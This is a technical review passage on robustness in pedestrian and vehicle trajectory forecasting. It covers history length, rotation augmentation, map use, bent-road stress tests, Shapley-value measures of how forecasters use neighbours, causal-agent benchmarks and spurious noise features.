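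The latest displacement in the motion history accounted for 68 percent of the total influence on the predicted path in the feed-forward network and 80 percent in RED, measured by how strongly the prediction reacts to a small change in each observed step. The displacement before it accounted for about 8 percent in both. The networks were then retrained on shorter and shorter histories. With a single displacement, the average ADE was 0.41 for the feed-forward network and 0.40 for RED, each 0.01 lower than with the full history. The likely reason is that a person's successive steps are nearly alike, with correlations ranging from 0.91 to 1.0.

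Later results are mostly consistent with this. Uhlemann and colleagues shortened the input of trained networks and saw no significant gain from more than two observed steps. In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024), two of the networks stopped improving at four steps, but another, PECNet, kept improving up to eight. Older positions can still be useful to a car because they help average out sensor jitter, of which the ETH-UCY tracks contain little.

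For the neighbours, the researchers gave each network the positions of the 12 nearest people, either their past or their true future.

| Extra input | Feed-forward network, average ADE | RED, average ADE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Neighbours' past | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Neighbours' true future | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Even adding everyone else's true future positions to the input did not improve the forecasts. With this input, the feed-forward network in one case predicted a path straight into a group of standing people. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions are either too complex to predict or too weak to affect the average error much.

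The second explanation fits how rarely people in these recordings have to avoid one another. But the experiment made it hard for the networks to benefit from information about neighbours. They received the neighbours as a plain list, sorted by distance and padded with zeros, so the same person could move to a different slot from one example to the next. With so many extra numbers and about two thousand pedestrians, a network can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. The result shows that two simple networks could not use the information, but a better design might be able to.

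### What rotation removes and what it leaves

Random rotation became a common part of training on ETH-UCY. Monti and colleagues, following Zhang and colleagues, apply it to each training batch. *Trajectron++* (2020) rotates every scene in fixed steps of 15 degrees, which gives 24 versions of each. It does the same for driving data because most cities in those datasets have streets on a rough grid.

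Training on rotated examples encourages a network to rotate its forecast when the input is rotated, so that $f(Rx) = R f(x)$ for any rotation $R$, but does not guarantee it. *TrajFlow* (2025) enforces this property by rotating each track until its last displacement points along the x-axis, making the prediction and rotating the result back. The prediction in this frame therefore cannot depend on the track's original direction on the map. The method needs a heading, which a person standing still does not have.

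Rotating tracks does not change how fast people walk, so a network can still learn the usual pace of its training scenes. *From Recognition to Prediction* (2020) reports that the average movement per 0.4-second step ranges from 0.18 metres (0.45 metres per second) in HOTEL to 0.46 metres (1.15 metres per second) in ETH, whose video is accelerated. The speeds that Xu and colleagues print are almost the same as the per-step figures, so theirs are probably in metres per step too, which would explain why they look so low.

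*TrajFlow* varies walking speed by multiplying each training track by a random factor between 0.3 and 1.7, so a walk at 1.3 metres per second can appear as anything from about 0.4 to 2.2. But scaling keeps the shape of a movement. If people in the training scenes often slow to half their speed and stop in front of a shop window, that pattern remains in the tracks after any rotation or scaling, and the network can still learn to expect it.

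A left turn is also still a left turn after rotation, so a network trained beside a busy left-hand entrance can learn to expect left turns from everybody. Mirroring half the examples removes this bias, as in *Probabilistic Pedestrian Forecasts from a Handheld Phone* (2026). It would also stop the network from learning a real local custom, such as keeping to the right on a crowded pavement.

These remedies all have the same drawback, because they remove environmental priors that are often true of the place they came from. If a robot works for years in one hospital corridor, its forecaster should use the fact that people walk along the corridor and that many turn in at the lifts. Relative coordinates remove the position of the lifts, and rotation removes the direction of the corridor. For a robot that will work in unknown buildings, the same information can make forecasts worse. The first robot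 needs to be tested on later recordings from the same corridor, and the second on recordings from unfamiliar buildings.

Huang, Tompkins and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction*, build the safe default into the network's output. Their forecaster starts from the constant velocity path and learns only a correction to it:

$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_{\text{CV}} + \Delta\hat{y}.$$

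A correction near zero gives a straight line at the person's own pace, so the network does not have to learn a typical speed. When trained on a single scene and tested on others, the method had lower errors than several models designed for robustness, including T-GNN. The corrections can still be specific to the training scene. If a wall there forces everyone to turn, the network has to learn that turn as a correction. Huang and colleagues therefore change the starting path during training to the one closest to the path the person actually took, so that the network has less of the turn to learn.

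### Giving the forecaster a map

A map or image of the scene seems a better way to convey layout, because it shows the walls directly. Layout is a real cause of movement, and a forecaster that ignores it will predict paths through walls. But a map also identifies the place, so a network can lower its training error either by learning that people turn at walls, which holds elsewhere, or by memorising where people went in one particular courtyard. Hagenus and colleagues warn against memorised map features for this reason.

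A network's heavy use of a map does not show which of the two it has learned. In the 2024 urban driving test, the map-based model Muse-VAE seemed to depend almost entirely on the map and the last two positions. Uhlemann and colleagues say that another model, Y-Net, relies so heavily on its map that they did not test it without one.

The handheld-phone forecaster has less opportunity to memorise the scene. Its input is a map square 25.6 metres wide that moves and turns with the person and extends further ahead of them than behind, so it contains neither their position in the scene nor their compass direction. If the person has hardly moved, training uses a random heading. A distinctive courtyard could still be recognisable within the square.

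A network may also ignore its image input. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models that plan a car's path from camera images and text. Replacing every image with a plain grey one changed the error by less than 1 percent, because the text already stated the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle in front. The models began to use the images only after the researchers removed those numbers and supplied three successive frames.

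### Bending the road ahead

The most direct way to find out whether a forecaster uses the layout is to change the layout. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, did this for cars. They took scenes from Argoverse, a driving dataset recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami, and bent the road in front of the car while leaving the road behind it unchanged. A point on the road at $(s_x, s_y)$, with $s_x$ measured forwards, moves to

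$$\tilde{s} = \big(s_x,\; s_y + f(s_x - b)\big),$$

where $f$ is zero for negative inputs, so the bend starts $b = 5$ metres ahead. The function $f$ produces a single turn, two opposite turns or a rippling road.

The bends must also be drivable. A car on a curve of radius $R$ can go no faster than $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, set to 0.7. If the car was going faster, the researchers reduced the speed in its recorded past motion. With the settings they use to illustrate a single turn, the limit is about 9 metres per second. A car at that speed covers 28 metres in the 3 seconds of the prediction, by which point the road has shifted about 10 metres to the side, so a forecaster that only extends the past motion predicts a path that leaves the road.

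For each scene and forecaster, a search tried different bends and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. The table shows the percentage of scenes with at least one such point.

| Forecaster | Original roads | Altered roads |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 63 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 66 |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0 | 0 |

The last row confirms that a car could follow the altered roads. The other rows show worst cases. For LaneGCN, the search found a bend that broke the prediction in 66 percent of scenes, but this doesn't mean that 66 percent of bends would break it. Bahari and colleagues also searched street maps for real places that resembled their altered scenes, and found locations in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where LaneGCN's predictions left the road. These examples don't measure the failure rate on ordinary streets.

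Bahari and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because the car's past motion is enough to predict its future in most training scenes. For example, a car in the middle of a bend is already turning. Training then does little to make the network learn from the map, and ordinary test scenes from the same cities do not expose this weakness. Extra training on altered scenes with the same kinds of bend reduced the share of scenes LaneGCN got wrong from 66 to 46 percent, without increasing its error on the original roads.

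### Following the lane by design

In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) removed past motion from the input to test whether reliance on it explains why forecasters neglect the map. On roads with two opposite turns, LaneGCN put 69 percent of its probability on off-road paths without the motion history and 64 percent with it, so this reliance does not seem to be the whole problem. Perhaps the model learned to predict straight ahead from the coordinates themselves, which are centred on the car with the x-axis pointing forwards. Aligning tracks with the heading removes compass directions, but it makes "straight ahead" the same direction in every example and so very easy to learn.

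Hallgarten and colleagues reduced off-road predictions by describing every position by its distance along a lane and its sideways offset from the lane's centre. Every road is straight in these coordinates, so a model that tends to predict straight-ahead motion will tend to follow the lane. LaneGCN's off-road probability on the same altered roads fell to 3.5 percent, but on the original roads the ADE of its best of six predictions rose from 0.65 to 0.74 metres.

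Two later studies kept ordinary coordinates. Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, added a training penalty that grows with a predicted point's distance from the road. The penalty applies to every predicted path, whereas ordinary training corrects only the path closest to the truth. Together with two other penalties, on driving direction and diversity, it reduced off-road errors on altered roads by an average of 37 percent. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, made the output a weighted average of the road's left and right edges. On altered roads, predictions from HPTR, a newer forecaster, left the road in 66 percent of scenes without this output and in 1 percent with it. On normal roads, the new output raised HPTR's best-of-six ADE from 0.88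 to 0.95.

That 1 percent is weak evidence of what the network has learned, because a mixture of the two edges always lies between them. Hallgarten and colleagues tested a very crude model that moves along the lane with a few fixed accelerations, and it also stayed on the double-turn roads 99 percent of the time. On ordinary roads its error was 2.41 metres, nearly four times LaneGCN's. An off-road count should therefore be reported with an accuracy figure. Abouelazm and colleagues provide better evidence from left U-turns, a manoeuvre absent from the training data, where the best-of-six ADE fell from 7.42 to 3.11 metres, although every prediction still missed the true endpoint by more than 2 metres.

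Pedestrians have no lanes, so none of these designs applies to them directly, and Abouelazm and colleagues leave pedestrians to future work. A researcher could still adapt the test by moving a wall or closing a doorway on the map and counting the predicted paths that run through it.

### A 31-metre error from swapped axes

Cui and colleagues report that one of their vision-language planners failed on a scene from Argoverse 2, where it had to predict 3 seconds of driving on a main road in Miami. The car went 27 metres forwards, but the planner predicted a path 15 metres to the side, with a final error of 31.1 metres. It used the convention of nuScenes, another driving dataset, in which the second coordinate points forwards, rather than the first as in Argoverse 2.

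Cui and colleagues use this extreme case to illustrate how a change of city affects a planner. They picked it from 50 candidates because the gap between the unadapted planner and their own method was so large. The unadapted planner's average final error in Miami was 8.65 metres.

The change in axis order is a distribution shift, since the data in use differ from the training data, but it is hardly a scene shift. The same street in Miami, saved with its axes in the other order, would not have caused the error. Further training on labelled drives from Pittsburgh, in the Argoverse 2 convention and with no data from Miami, turned the predicted path forwards and reduced the final error to 7.3 metres. Swapping the two coordinates of the original prediction would also have turned it forwards, but it would have ended about 12 metres short. Only that remaining error could reflect how people drive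 in Miami.

The HOTEL result also partly reflects the choice of coordinates. Whoever converted each ETH-UCY scene from pixels to metres chose its axes, and "vertical" in HOTEL does not mean north. If HOTEL's axes had been turned by 90 degrees, its tracks would have run the same way as those in the other scenes. The 0.15 metres of error that random rotation removed would then probably not have appeared, even though the pedestrians' movements were the same. Before attributing an error to a new place, researchers can easily rule out this cause by converting every dataset to one convention or by aligning every track with its heading.

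## Whether forecasters use the right neighbours

Most forecasters take other people's tracks as input along with the target's own. A network can learn real interactions from these tracks, such as people stepping aside for someone coming towards them, but it can also learn spurious correlations, such as people walking faster whenever a group is standing in the far corner.

Three questions about neighbours are easy to confuse: whether the target would have walked differently if a particular neighbour had not been there, whether the model's prediction depends on that neighbour, and whether the model still predicts well when the crowd becomes denser or thinner. The answers can differ. One model may predict well in a new crowd because it uses no information about neighbours, and another may depend heavily on a neighbour whom the target never noticed.

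### Real walkers in virtual crowds

Recordings rarely show which neighbours a person responds to, because nobody can replay a street scene with one person missing. Virtual reality allows something close to that. *Is the neighborhood of interaction in human crowds metric, topological, or visual?* reports an experiment in which participants walked freely in a 12 by 14 metre area while a headset showed them 12 virtual people, whom they had to walk with. After a few seconds, some of the virtual people turned 10 degrees to the left or right, and the researchers measured how far the participant turned with them.

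Pedestrians can respond to neighbours several metres away. In *The visual coupling between neighbours explains local interactions underlying human ‘flocking’*, participants turned by 9.55 degrees when the nearest virtual people were 1.8 metres away and by 5.16 degrees when they were 8 metres away. Extrapolating this decline linearly gives a range of at least 15 metres for neighbours in full view. Inside a crowd, where people partly hide one another, the influence seems to fade faster with distance.

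A person trying to stay with a group watches it more closely than a stranger crossing a square would. The experiments therefore show that neighbours can influence a walker's path, but not how often they do so on an ordinary street.

### Shapley values for neighbours

Schöller and colleagues tested the use of neighbours by retraining networks with and without them. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) instead analyses networks that are already trained. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the inputs (the target's own past and each neighbour), and the winnings are the accuracy of the forecast.

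For an input $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\big(\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\big),$$

where $\nu(S)$ is the model's accuracy when it receives only the inputs in $S$. The bracket is the gain from adding $i$ to that subset, and the fraction in front averages the gain over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive.

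Suppose a forecast's error is 0.50 metres with no neighbours, 0.30 with only neighbour A, 0.50 with only neighbour B, and 0.20 with both. Adding A first removes 0.20 metres of error, and adding A after B removes 0.30, so A's value is the average, 0.25. Adding B first removes nothing, and adding B after A removes 0.10, so B's value is 0.05. The two values add up to the total improvement of 0.30 metres.

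Computing $\nu(S)$ requires a way to withhold an input. The models represent a scene as a graph, with a link from each neighbour to the target, and combine information only over existing links. Makansi and colleagues therefore cut a neighbour's link, and the model runs as if that neighbour had never been in the scene. Setting the neighbour's coordinates to zero would instead represent a person standing at the origin. The researchers can't remove the target in the same way, so they replace the target's past with that of someone standing still.

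Neighbours enter and leave scenes, so a plain average over a dataset is misleading. Makansi and colleagues instead take the highest value among the neighbours in each scene, because usually only a few neighbours affect a given person, and average these values over all scenes. They call the result the social interaction score.

Even a positive score may mean little, since almost any additional track might improve a forecast by chance. So they also added a random neighbour, taken from another scene or from another time in the same one, who cannot have influenced the target. If real neighbours score no higher than the random one, the model gets no useful information from them.

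On ETH-UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and nuScenes, the real neighbours' score was close to zero and almost identical to the random neighbour's. On SportVU, which tracks professional basketball players and the ball, real neighbours scored well above random ones. The same contrast appears when all neighbours are withheld at once. The table gives the ADE of the best prediction for *Trajectron++* and for a version that Makansi and colleagues modified to have a separate link for each neighbour. Errors are comparable only within a row.

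| Dataset | *Trajectron++*, all neighbours | No neighbours | Modified version, all neighbours | No neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stanford Drone | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| SportVU | 4.86 | 6.62 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

The basketball row shows that these networks can use neighbours. On ETH-UCY, either there is little to learn from neighbours or the networks fail to learn it. In both cases, a good ETH-UCY score is no evidence that a forecaster has learned how pedestrians interact, even if the paper introducing it presents interaction as its main contribution.

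Makansi and colleagues caution that a near-zero value may mean either that the neighbour had no influence or that the model failed to pick the influence up. Such a value reveals a fault in the model only if researchers already know that the influence exists. A positive value does not prove influence either. Two strangers who stop at the same red light slow down together, so one's track helps to predict the other's, although neither affects the other. Makansi and colleagues therefore allow a causal reading only where there is no such hidden common cause.

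### Helpful and harmful neighbours that cancel out

A small total effect can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, calculated Shapley values for individual neighbours in driving data. For QEANet, a forecaster they trained on nuScenes, a few neighbours improved the forecast and many made it worse. Its best-of-ten ADE was 1.12 metres with no neighbours, 1.05 with all of them and 0.96 with only the helpful ones. Comparing only the first two figures would make the neighbours seem nearly useless.

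That last figure overstates how much neighbours help, because Jost and colleagues used the recorded future to decide which of them had helped. Even if every neighbour shifted the forecast at random, keeping only the shifts that happened to bring it closer to the recorded path would lower the error. A forecaster in use could not choose neighbours this way, because the future would not yet be known.

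Their comparison of training runs is stronger evidence. They trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tested which neighbours helped each network's predictions in each scene. The results for the five networks agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Rerunning a single network gave nearly the same result each time, so the disagreement comes from training. If the networks had learned how drivers actually respond to one another, roughly the same neighbours should have helped all five.

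### Removing irrelevant road users from Waymo scenes

Testing whether a model depends on the wrong neighbours requires knowing which neighbours are relevant. For *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), labellers watched 20-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would change how a human drove the recording car. Five people labelled each scene. A road user counted as causal if at least one of them marked it, and as non-causal otherwise. This rule is deliberately cautious, because deleting a relevant road user mislabelled as non-causal would spoil the test. Even so, only 13 percent of road users counted as causal on average.

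Roelofs and colleagues then deleted road users from the input and had each forecaster predict the recording car's path again. If the deleted ones really were irrelevant, the true path stays the same and the forecast should too. The average error is a poor measure of this, because deletion improved the forecast of the MultiPath++ model in 43 percent of scenes, and improvements cancel out deteriorations. They therefore averaged the size of the change, ignoring its sign:

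$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,\text{ADE}_i^{\text{after}} - \text{ADE}_i^{\text{before}}\,\big|.$$

The ADE here is for the best of six predictions, in metres. The last three columns of the table give the average size of the change.

| Forecaster | ADE before | ADE after deleting all non-causal | Change, all non-causal deleted | Change, equal number of non-causal deleted | Change, all causal deleted |
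|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 0.042 | 0.122 |

The average error barely changes, but the error in a single scene typically changes by 26 to 38 percent of the original error. Deleting all the irrelevant neighbours changes the forecasts nearly as much as deleting all the relevant ones.

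For the equal-number column, Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal road users as the scene had causal ones, and the change shrank to between a third and two-fifths of the change from deleting the causal ones. The forecasters therefore do distinguish between the two groups, but a scene contains so many non-causal road users that their small effects add up.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. The networks may have overfitted to chance patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. Nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data, which would make the deletion a distribution shift. Or the networks may infer where the road runs from the cars parked along it and make too little use of the map, since some forecasts broke traffic rules once those cars were deleted. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training helped a little. In a version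 of MultiPath++ trained to predict all road users, it reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also lowered the error on untouched scenes.

### One person who affects another through a third

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) raise two objections to this benchmark in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. One is that the labels leave out indirect influence. Roelofs and colleagues told their labellers not to reason about chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars only the one directly in front counts as causal, although the first car's braking would eventually stop them all.

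An invented example with three pedestrians shows why this matters. Ann, the target, walks straight ahead at 0.5 metres per 0.4-second time step. Ben walks ahead of her and slightly to the left. Carl approaches Ben from behind a kiosk that hides Carl from Ann throughout. Ben moves right, into Ann's path, to let Carl pass. Ann keeps her pace for four time steps and then slows to 0.25 metres per step behind Ben, so she covers 4 metres in twelve steps. Without Carl, Ben would have walked straight on, and Ann would have covered 6 metres.

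The difference between Ann's two paths is zero for the first four steps and then grows by 0.25 metres per step to 2 metres. Its average over the twelve steps is 9 / 12 = 0.75 metres, which is the size of Carl's effect on Ann. Ben's effect is also 0.75 metres, since she would have kept her pace without him too. Ben influences Ann directly, while Carl's influence is indirect because she never saw him.

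A labeller who followed the instructions would mark Carl as non-causal. The benchmark would then delete Carl but still score the forecast against the path on which Ann slowed down. A forecaster that modelled the whole chain would correctly predict that Ann keeps her pace without Carl there, and its ADE would rise from 0 to 0.75 metres. A forecaster that uses no data on Carl would make the same prediction both times and pass.

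Carl's track is useful only until Ben starts to step aside. If Ben does so during the observed 3.2 seconds, a forecaster can infer the obstruction from his own track.

The other objection is that removing several neighbours together can change the target's path even when removing any one of them would not. If two people stand side by side in a doorway, removing one leaves it blocked, but removing both clears it. In the simulations of Rahimi and colleagues, the target often changed course when more than two neighbours whose individual removal had no effect were removed together. Part of the change that Roelofs and colleagues measured may therefore have been the correct response.

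It is hard to say how large a part this plays. Roelofs and colleagues knew of the doorway problem, and their labellers looked at whole scenes, so most would presumably have marked both people. Most of the deleted road users were also far from the car. The objection about indirect influence seems more serious, because the instructions themselves produced the gap.

### Simulated scenes with one person missing

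In a simulation, researchers can replay a scene with one person missing. Rahimi and colleagues simulated pedestrians with ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance), a hand-written model of walking. At each moment, every simulated person assumes that the others will keep their current velocity, works out which velocities would avoid a collision, and picks the one closest to their preferred velocity. In this version, people see only others who are close enough and within a 210-degree field of view.

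Rahimi and colleagues ran each scene in full, then reran it once for each neighbour with that neighbour removed. The full scene and each rerun form a counterfactual pair, and the neighbour's true effect $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the average distance between the target's paths in the two scenes. A neighbour with an effect below 0.02 counts as non-causal. A neighbour with an effect above 0.1 counts as a direct influence if the target sees them at any step, and as an indirect influence otherwise.

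The distance between a forecaster's predictions for the two scenes of a pair, $\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i$, is its estimate of the neighbour's effect, and the causal error is $|\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i - \mathcal{E}_i|$. For six forecasters, the average causal error was 0.02 to 0.05 for non-causal neighbours, 0.33 to 0.72 for direct ones and 0.35 to 0.72 for indirect ones. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that forecasters are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours and that the greater problem is underestimating the effects of relevant ones, especially indirect ones.

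The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A low error for irrelevant (non-causal) neighbours does not show that a forecaster distinguishes them from relevant ones, because a model that ignored every neighbour would score below 0.02 on this measure, better than any of the six. The most accurate of the six forecasters, with an ADE of 0.24, also had the largest causal errors for relevant neighbours, and the one with the smallest errors for relevant neighbours had the largest for irrelevant ones.

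### Training a network on the size of each effect

Rahimi and colleagues then used the known effects to train AutoBots, one of the stronger forecasters they had tested. The encoder turns the full scene into a vector $p_\varnothing$ and the scene without neighbour $i$ into a vector $p_i$. The distance between them,

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{p_\varnothing^\top p_i}{\lVert p_\varnothing\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert},$$

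should be small if the neighbour hardly mattered and large if they mattered a lot. Two alternative training terms encourage this.

The contrastive loss needs only a yes-or-no label. It takes one causal neighbour, with distance $d_+$, and compares it with the non-causal neighbours $k$ in the scene:

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k} e^{(d_k - d_+)/\tau}\Big).$$

This is a shorter form of the loss, based on the paper's explanation. The condition in the paper's printed formula would select causal neighbours for the sum, apparently by mistake. The loss falls as $d_+$ grows beyond the other distances, and $\tau$ controls how sharply it responds. The loss treats all causal neighbours alike, so one who shifts the target by 0.2 metres should end up as far away as one who shifts it by 0.75 metres.

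The ranking loss uses the measured effects. It takes two neighbours with $\mathcal{E}_i < \mathcal{E}_j$ and penalises the network unless their distances are in the same order, with a small margin $m$ between them:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; d_i - d_j + m).$$

Both losses reduced the causal error on new scenes of the same kind, and the ranking loss reduced it more. Rahimi and colleagues also tested two shifts. For the density shift, they increased the average number of people in a scene from 13 to 30 and placed many of the added people behind the target, which raised the number of non-causal neighbours from about one to nine. For the layout shift, they moved the walkers from an open area into a narrow street, with 21 people per scene. The network trained with the ranking loss generally had the lowest prediction error on both shifts. Roelofs and colleagues' remedy of randomly deleting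 non-causal neighbours during training did less well.

These tests change the crowd and the layout but keep the rules of walking the same, which is impossible with recordings. The result is limited, though, because a network would pass if it learned only ORCA, the collision-avoidance rules that every simulated person follows. Real people follow other rules, and ORCA predicts their movement badly, with an ADE of 1.28 on ETH-UCY compared with 0.51 for AutoBots.

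### Transfer to ETH-UCY with a quarter of the data

Nobody has counterfactual pairs for ETH-UCY, so Rahimi and colleagues trained on two tasks at once. The network learned to predict paths from the real recordings and to rank neighbours in the simulated scenes:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}}^{\text{real}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{causal}}^{\text{sim}}.$$

The table gives the ADE in metres for a single prediction, averaged over the five scenes. The middle column is for a network simply trained to predict both simulated and real paths.

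| Real training data used | AutoBots | With simulated paths added | With ranking loss on simulated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.516 |
| 50 percent | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.499 |
| 100 percent | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.494 |

Training with the ranking loss on a quarter of the real data gives an error of 0.516 m, against 0.517 m for AutoBots trained on all of it. The difference is negligible, but matching the full-data result with a quarter of the recordings is useful for anyone who has only filmed a new place briefly. However, the improvement needed was small, because AutoBots gets only 4 percent worse with a quarter of the data.

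It is less clear that the ranking loss reduces error by helping the network use neighbours better. If it did, the reduction should be largest in the most crowded scenes. With a quarter of the data, the ranking loss lowers the error by 0.036 metres on ETH and 0.026 on HOTEL, the two least crowded scenes, but by only 0.007 on UNIV, by far the most crowded. With all the data, the reductions are 0.038, 0.038 and 0.011 metres. The extra task may just keep the encoder from overfitting the training scenes. Withholding all neighbours from the networks trained with and without the ranking loss, a method Makansi and colleagues used, would help to decide. If the network trained with the loss were still more accurate, its advantage would come from something other than its use of neighbours.

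The method also helped on basketball data, where people do react to one another constantly. There the ADE fell from 0.562 to 0.544 metres.

### Real crowds of different densities

ETH-UCY covers only a narrow range of crowding. Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023) report average densities from 0.13 people per square metre in HOTEL to 0.38 in UNIV in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*. They compared these scenes with laboratory recordings from Jülich, Germany, in which people walked in both directions through a corridor 4 metres wide, at average densities of up to 3 per square metre.

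*Social LSTM*, which pools information from neighbours, was slightly more accurate than a plain LSTM on ETH-UCY but less accurate in the corridor. Its error tended to rise with density. In dense crowds, where neighbours constrain people most, it also predicted more collisions than the plain LSTM, and in some cases more than the constant velocity model.

Korbmacher and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of data, so their result shows that pooling can fail at high density even when the training data are dense. It doesn't test whether a forecaster trained on sparse crowds works in dense ones. A likely reason for the failure is that pooling sums over everyone in a grid cell, so the network can't distinguish individuals when the cell is full.

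The ADE alone would have hidden part of the problem, since even the constant velocity model's error appeared to fall as the corridor filled up. People in a packed corridor cannot go far in 4.8 seconds, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. Counting collisions adds information but is also imperfect, because friends who walk shoulder to shoulder are counted as colliding. When Korbmacher and colleagues added a penalty for imminent collisions to the training of *Social LSTM*, it predicted half as many collisions on the sparse data with no loss of accuracy.

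### Telling robustness from blindness

The constant velocity model would get a perfect score on the benchmark of Roelofs and colleagues, because it does not use neighbours as input and so its forecast cannot change when they are removed. Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) make the same point about their forecaster, CRiTIC, in *Curb Your Attention*. CRiTIC contains a small network that predicts which road users influence which others, and a gate that blocks information from the rest. A threshold sets how many links stay open. With none open, the model would be completely robust but would ignore all interactions between road users.

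With fewer links open, CRiTIC was more robust to the deletion of non-causal road users but less accurate on untouched scenes. Deleting these road users changed the error of MTR, the forecaster on which CRiTIC builds, by 21.5 percent. The change was 16.0 percent for CRiTIC with 20 percent of links open and 9.9 percent with 4 percent open. On untouched scenes, the ADE rose from 0.339 metres for MTR to 0.362 and then 0.389 metres for these two versions of CRiTIC. The version with 4 percent of links open has probably closed some that mattered, since labellers considered 13 percent of road users relevant to the recording car. The two shares are not strictly comparable, however, because the 4 percent is a share of the links between all pairs of road users.

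Wayformer may be a similar case. Roelofs and colleagues compared models' predicted paths before and after deleting road users. Wayformer's paths changed the least, both when the deleted road users were irrelevant and when they were relevant.

To tell whether a model ignores only irrelevant neighbours or all of them, researchers need to test it twice, once with the irrelevant neighbours removed and once with the relevant ones removed. A robust model's predictions change only in the second test, and if they change in neither, the model is ignoring all its neighbours. Jost and colleagues report both tests for MTR, whose error changed by 12.7 percent without the non-causal road users and by 61.7 percent without the causal ones, so it clearly does use its neighbours. When they added a module that compresses information about neighbours, these figures fell to 11.6 and 58.1 percent. Since both fell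 by a similar proportion, the module seems to have reduced the influence of neighbours in general without making the model more selective.

A forecaster can react strongly to a neighbour and still react wrongly. Using Shapley values, Jost and colleagues found that the road users whom people had labelled as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's forecast. A full test has to compare the change in the forecast with the change in the true path. Rahimi and colleagues' causal error makes this comparison, which has so far required simulated people.

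The virtual-reality experiments suggest a way to test this with real people. Researchers could give a forecaster the tracks of a participant and the virtual crowd, ending just after the crowd turns but before the participant responds. The predicted path should turn by about 10 degrees when the neighbours are 1.8 metres away and about 5 degrees when they are 8 metres away. A forecaster that ignores neighbours would predict a straight line in both cases.

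## Noise level as a false cue, and training for invariance

Many trackers give each position a noise level, which indicates how uncertain it is. A forecaster can use the noise level to give uncertain positions less weight, but it can also learn a false association from it. If high noise levels happen to coincide with sharp turns in the training scenes, a network can lower its training error by predicting a turn whenever the noise level is high. If a new tracker then gives every pedestrian a high noise level, the network will predict turns for all of them.

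*Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (Liu, Cadei and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test for this mistake and a training method to prevent it.

### Laws, styles and spurious features

Both the test and the method use a causal scheme that sorts the hidden influences in movement data into three groups. Invariant laws, such as inertia and the tendency to head for a goal, apply to everyone everywhere. Motion styles, such as how much distance people keep from each other and whether they pass on the left or the right, also cause movement but vary by place. Spurious features, such as the noise level, are correlated with the future path but don't cause it.

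The scheme separates styles from spurious features because they lead to different errors in a new place. A forecaster trained where people pass on the right will predict the wrong side in a town where they pass on the left, but somebody could still walk the predicted path. The correlation with a spurious feature can weaken, grow or reverse in a new place, and the resulting prediction may be implausible. Liu and colleagues therefore want a forecaster to discard spurious features but to keep styles and adapt them.

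Whether a feature is spurious also depends on what other information the forecaster has. If a tracker misses half the people in a dense crowd, high noise readings for the other half indicate that more people are present than the input shows, so predicting detours may be correct. The noise reading is useless only if the input already includes everyone's position.

### Why noise might go with turning

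Crowding could produce the false link between noise level and turning. In a crowd, people hide one another from the camera, which adds noise to their recorded positions, and they turn to step around one another. Noise and turning then occur together although neither causes the other, and a network trained on such data can use the noise level to predict turns. Liu and colleagues point out that an update to the detection software could abruptly change the noise pattern without changing how people walk.

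Human annotators marked the positions in the ETH-UCY recordings and no noise readings exist, so the researchers had to invent readings to test whether forecasters make this mistake.

### The artificial noise reading

They gave each person a third input at every time step, next to the two coordinates. If $p_t$ is the person's position at step $t$ and $v_t = p_{t+1} - p_t$ is the movement to the next position, the reading $\sigma_t$ is

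$$\sigma_t = \alpha\,(\gamma_t + 1), \qquad \text{where}\;\; \gamma_t = \lVert v_{t+8} - v_t \rVert^2 .$$

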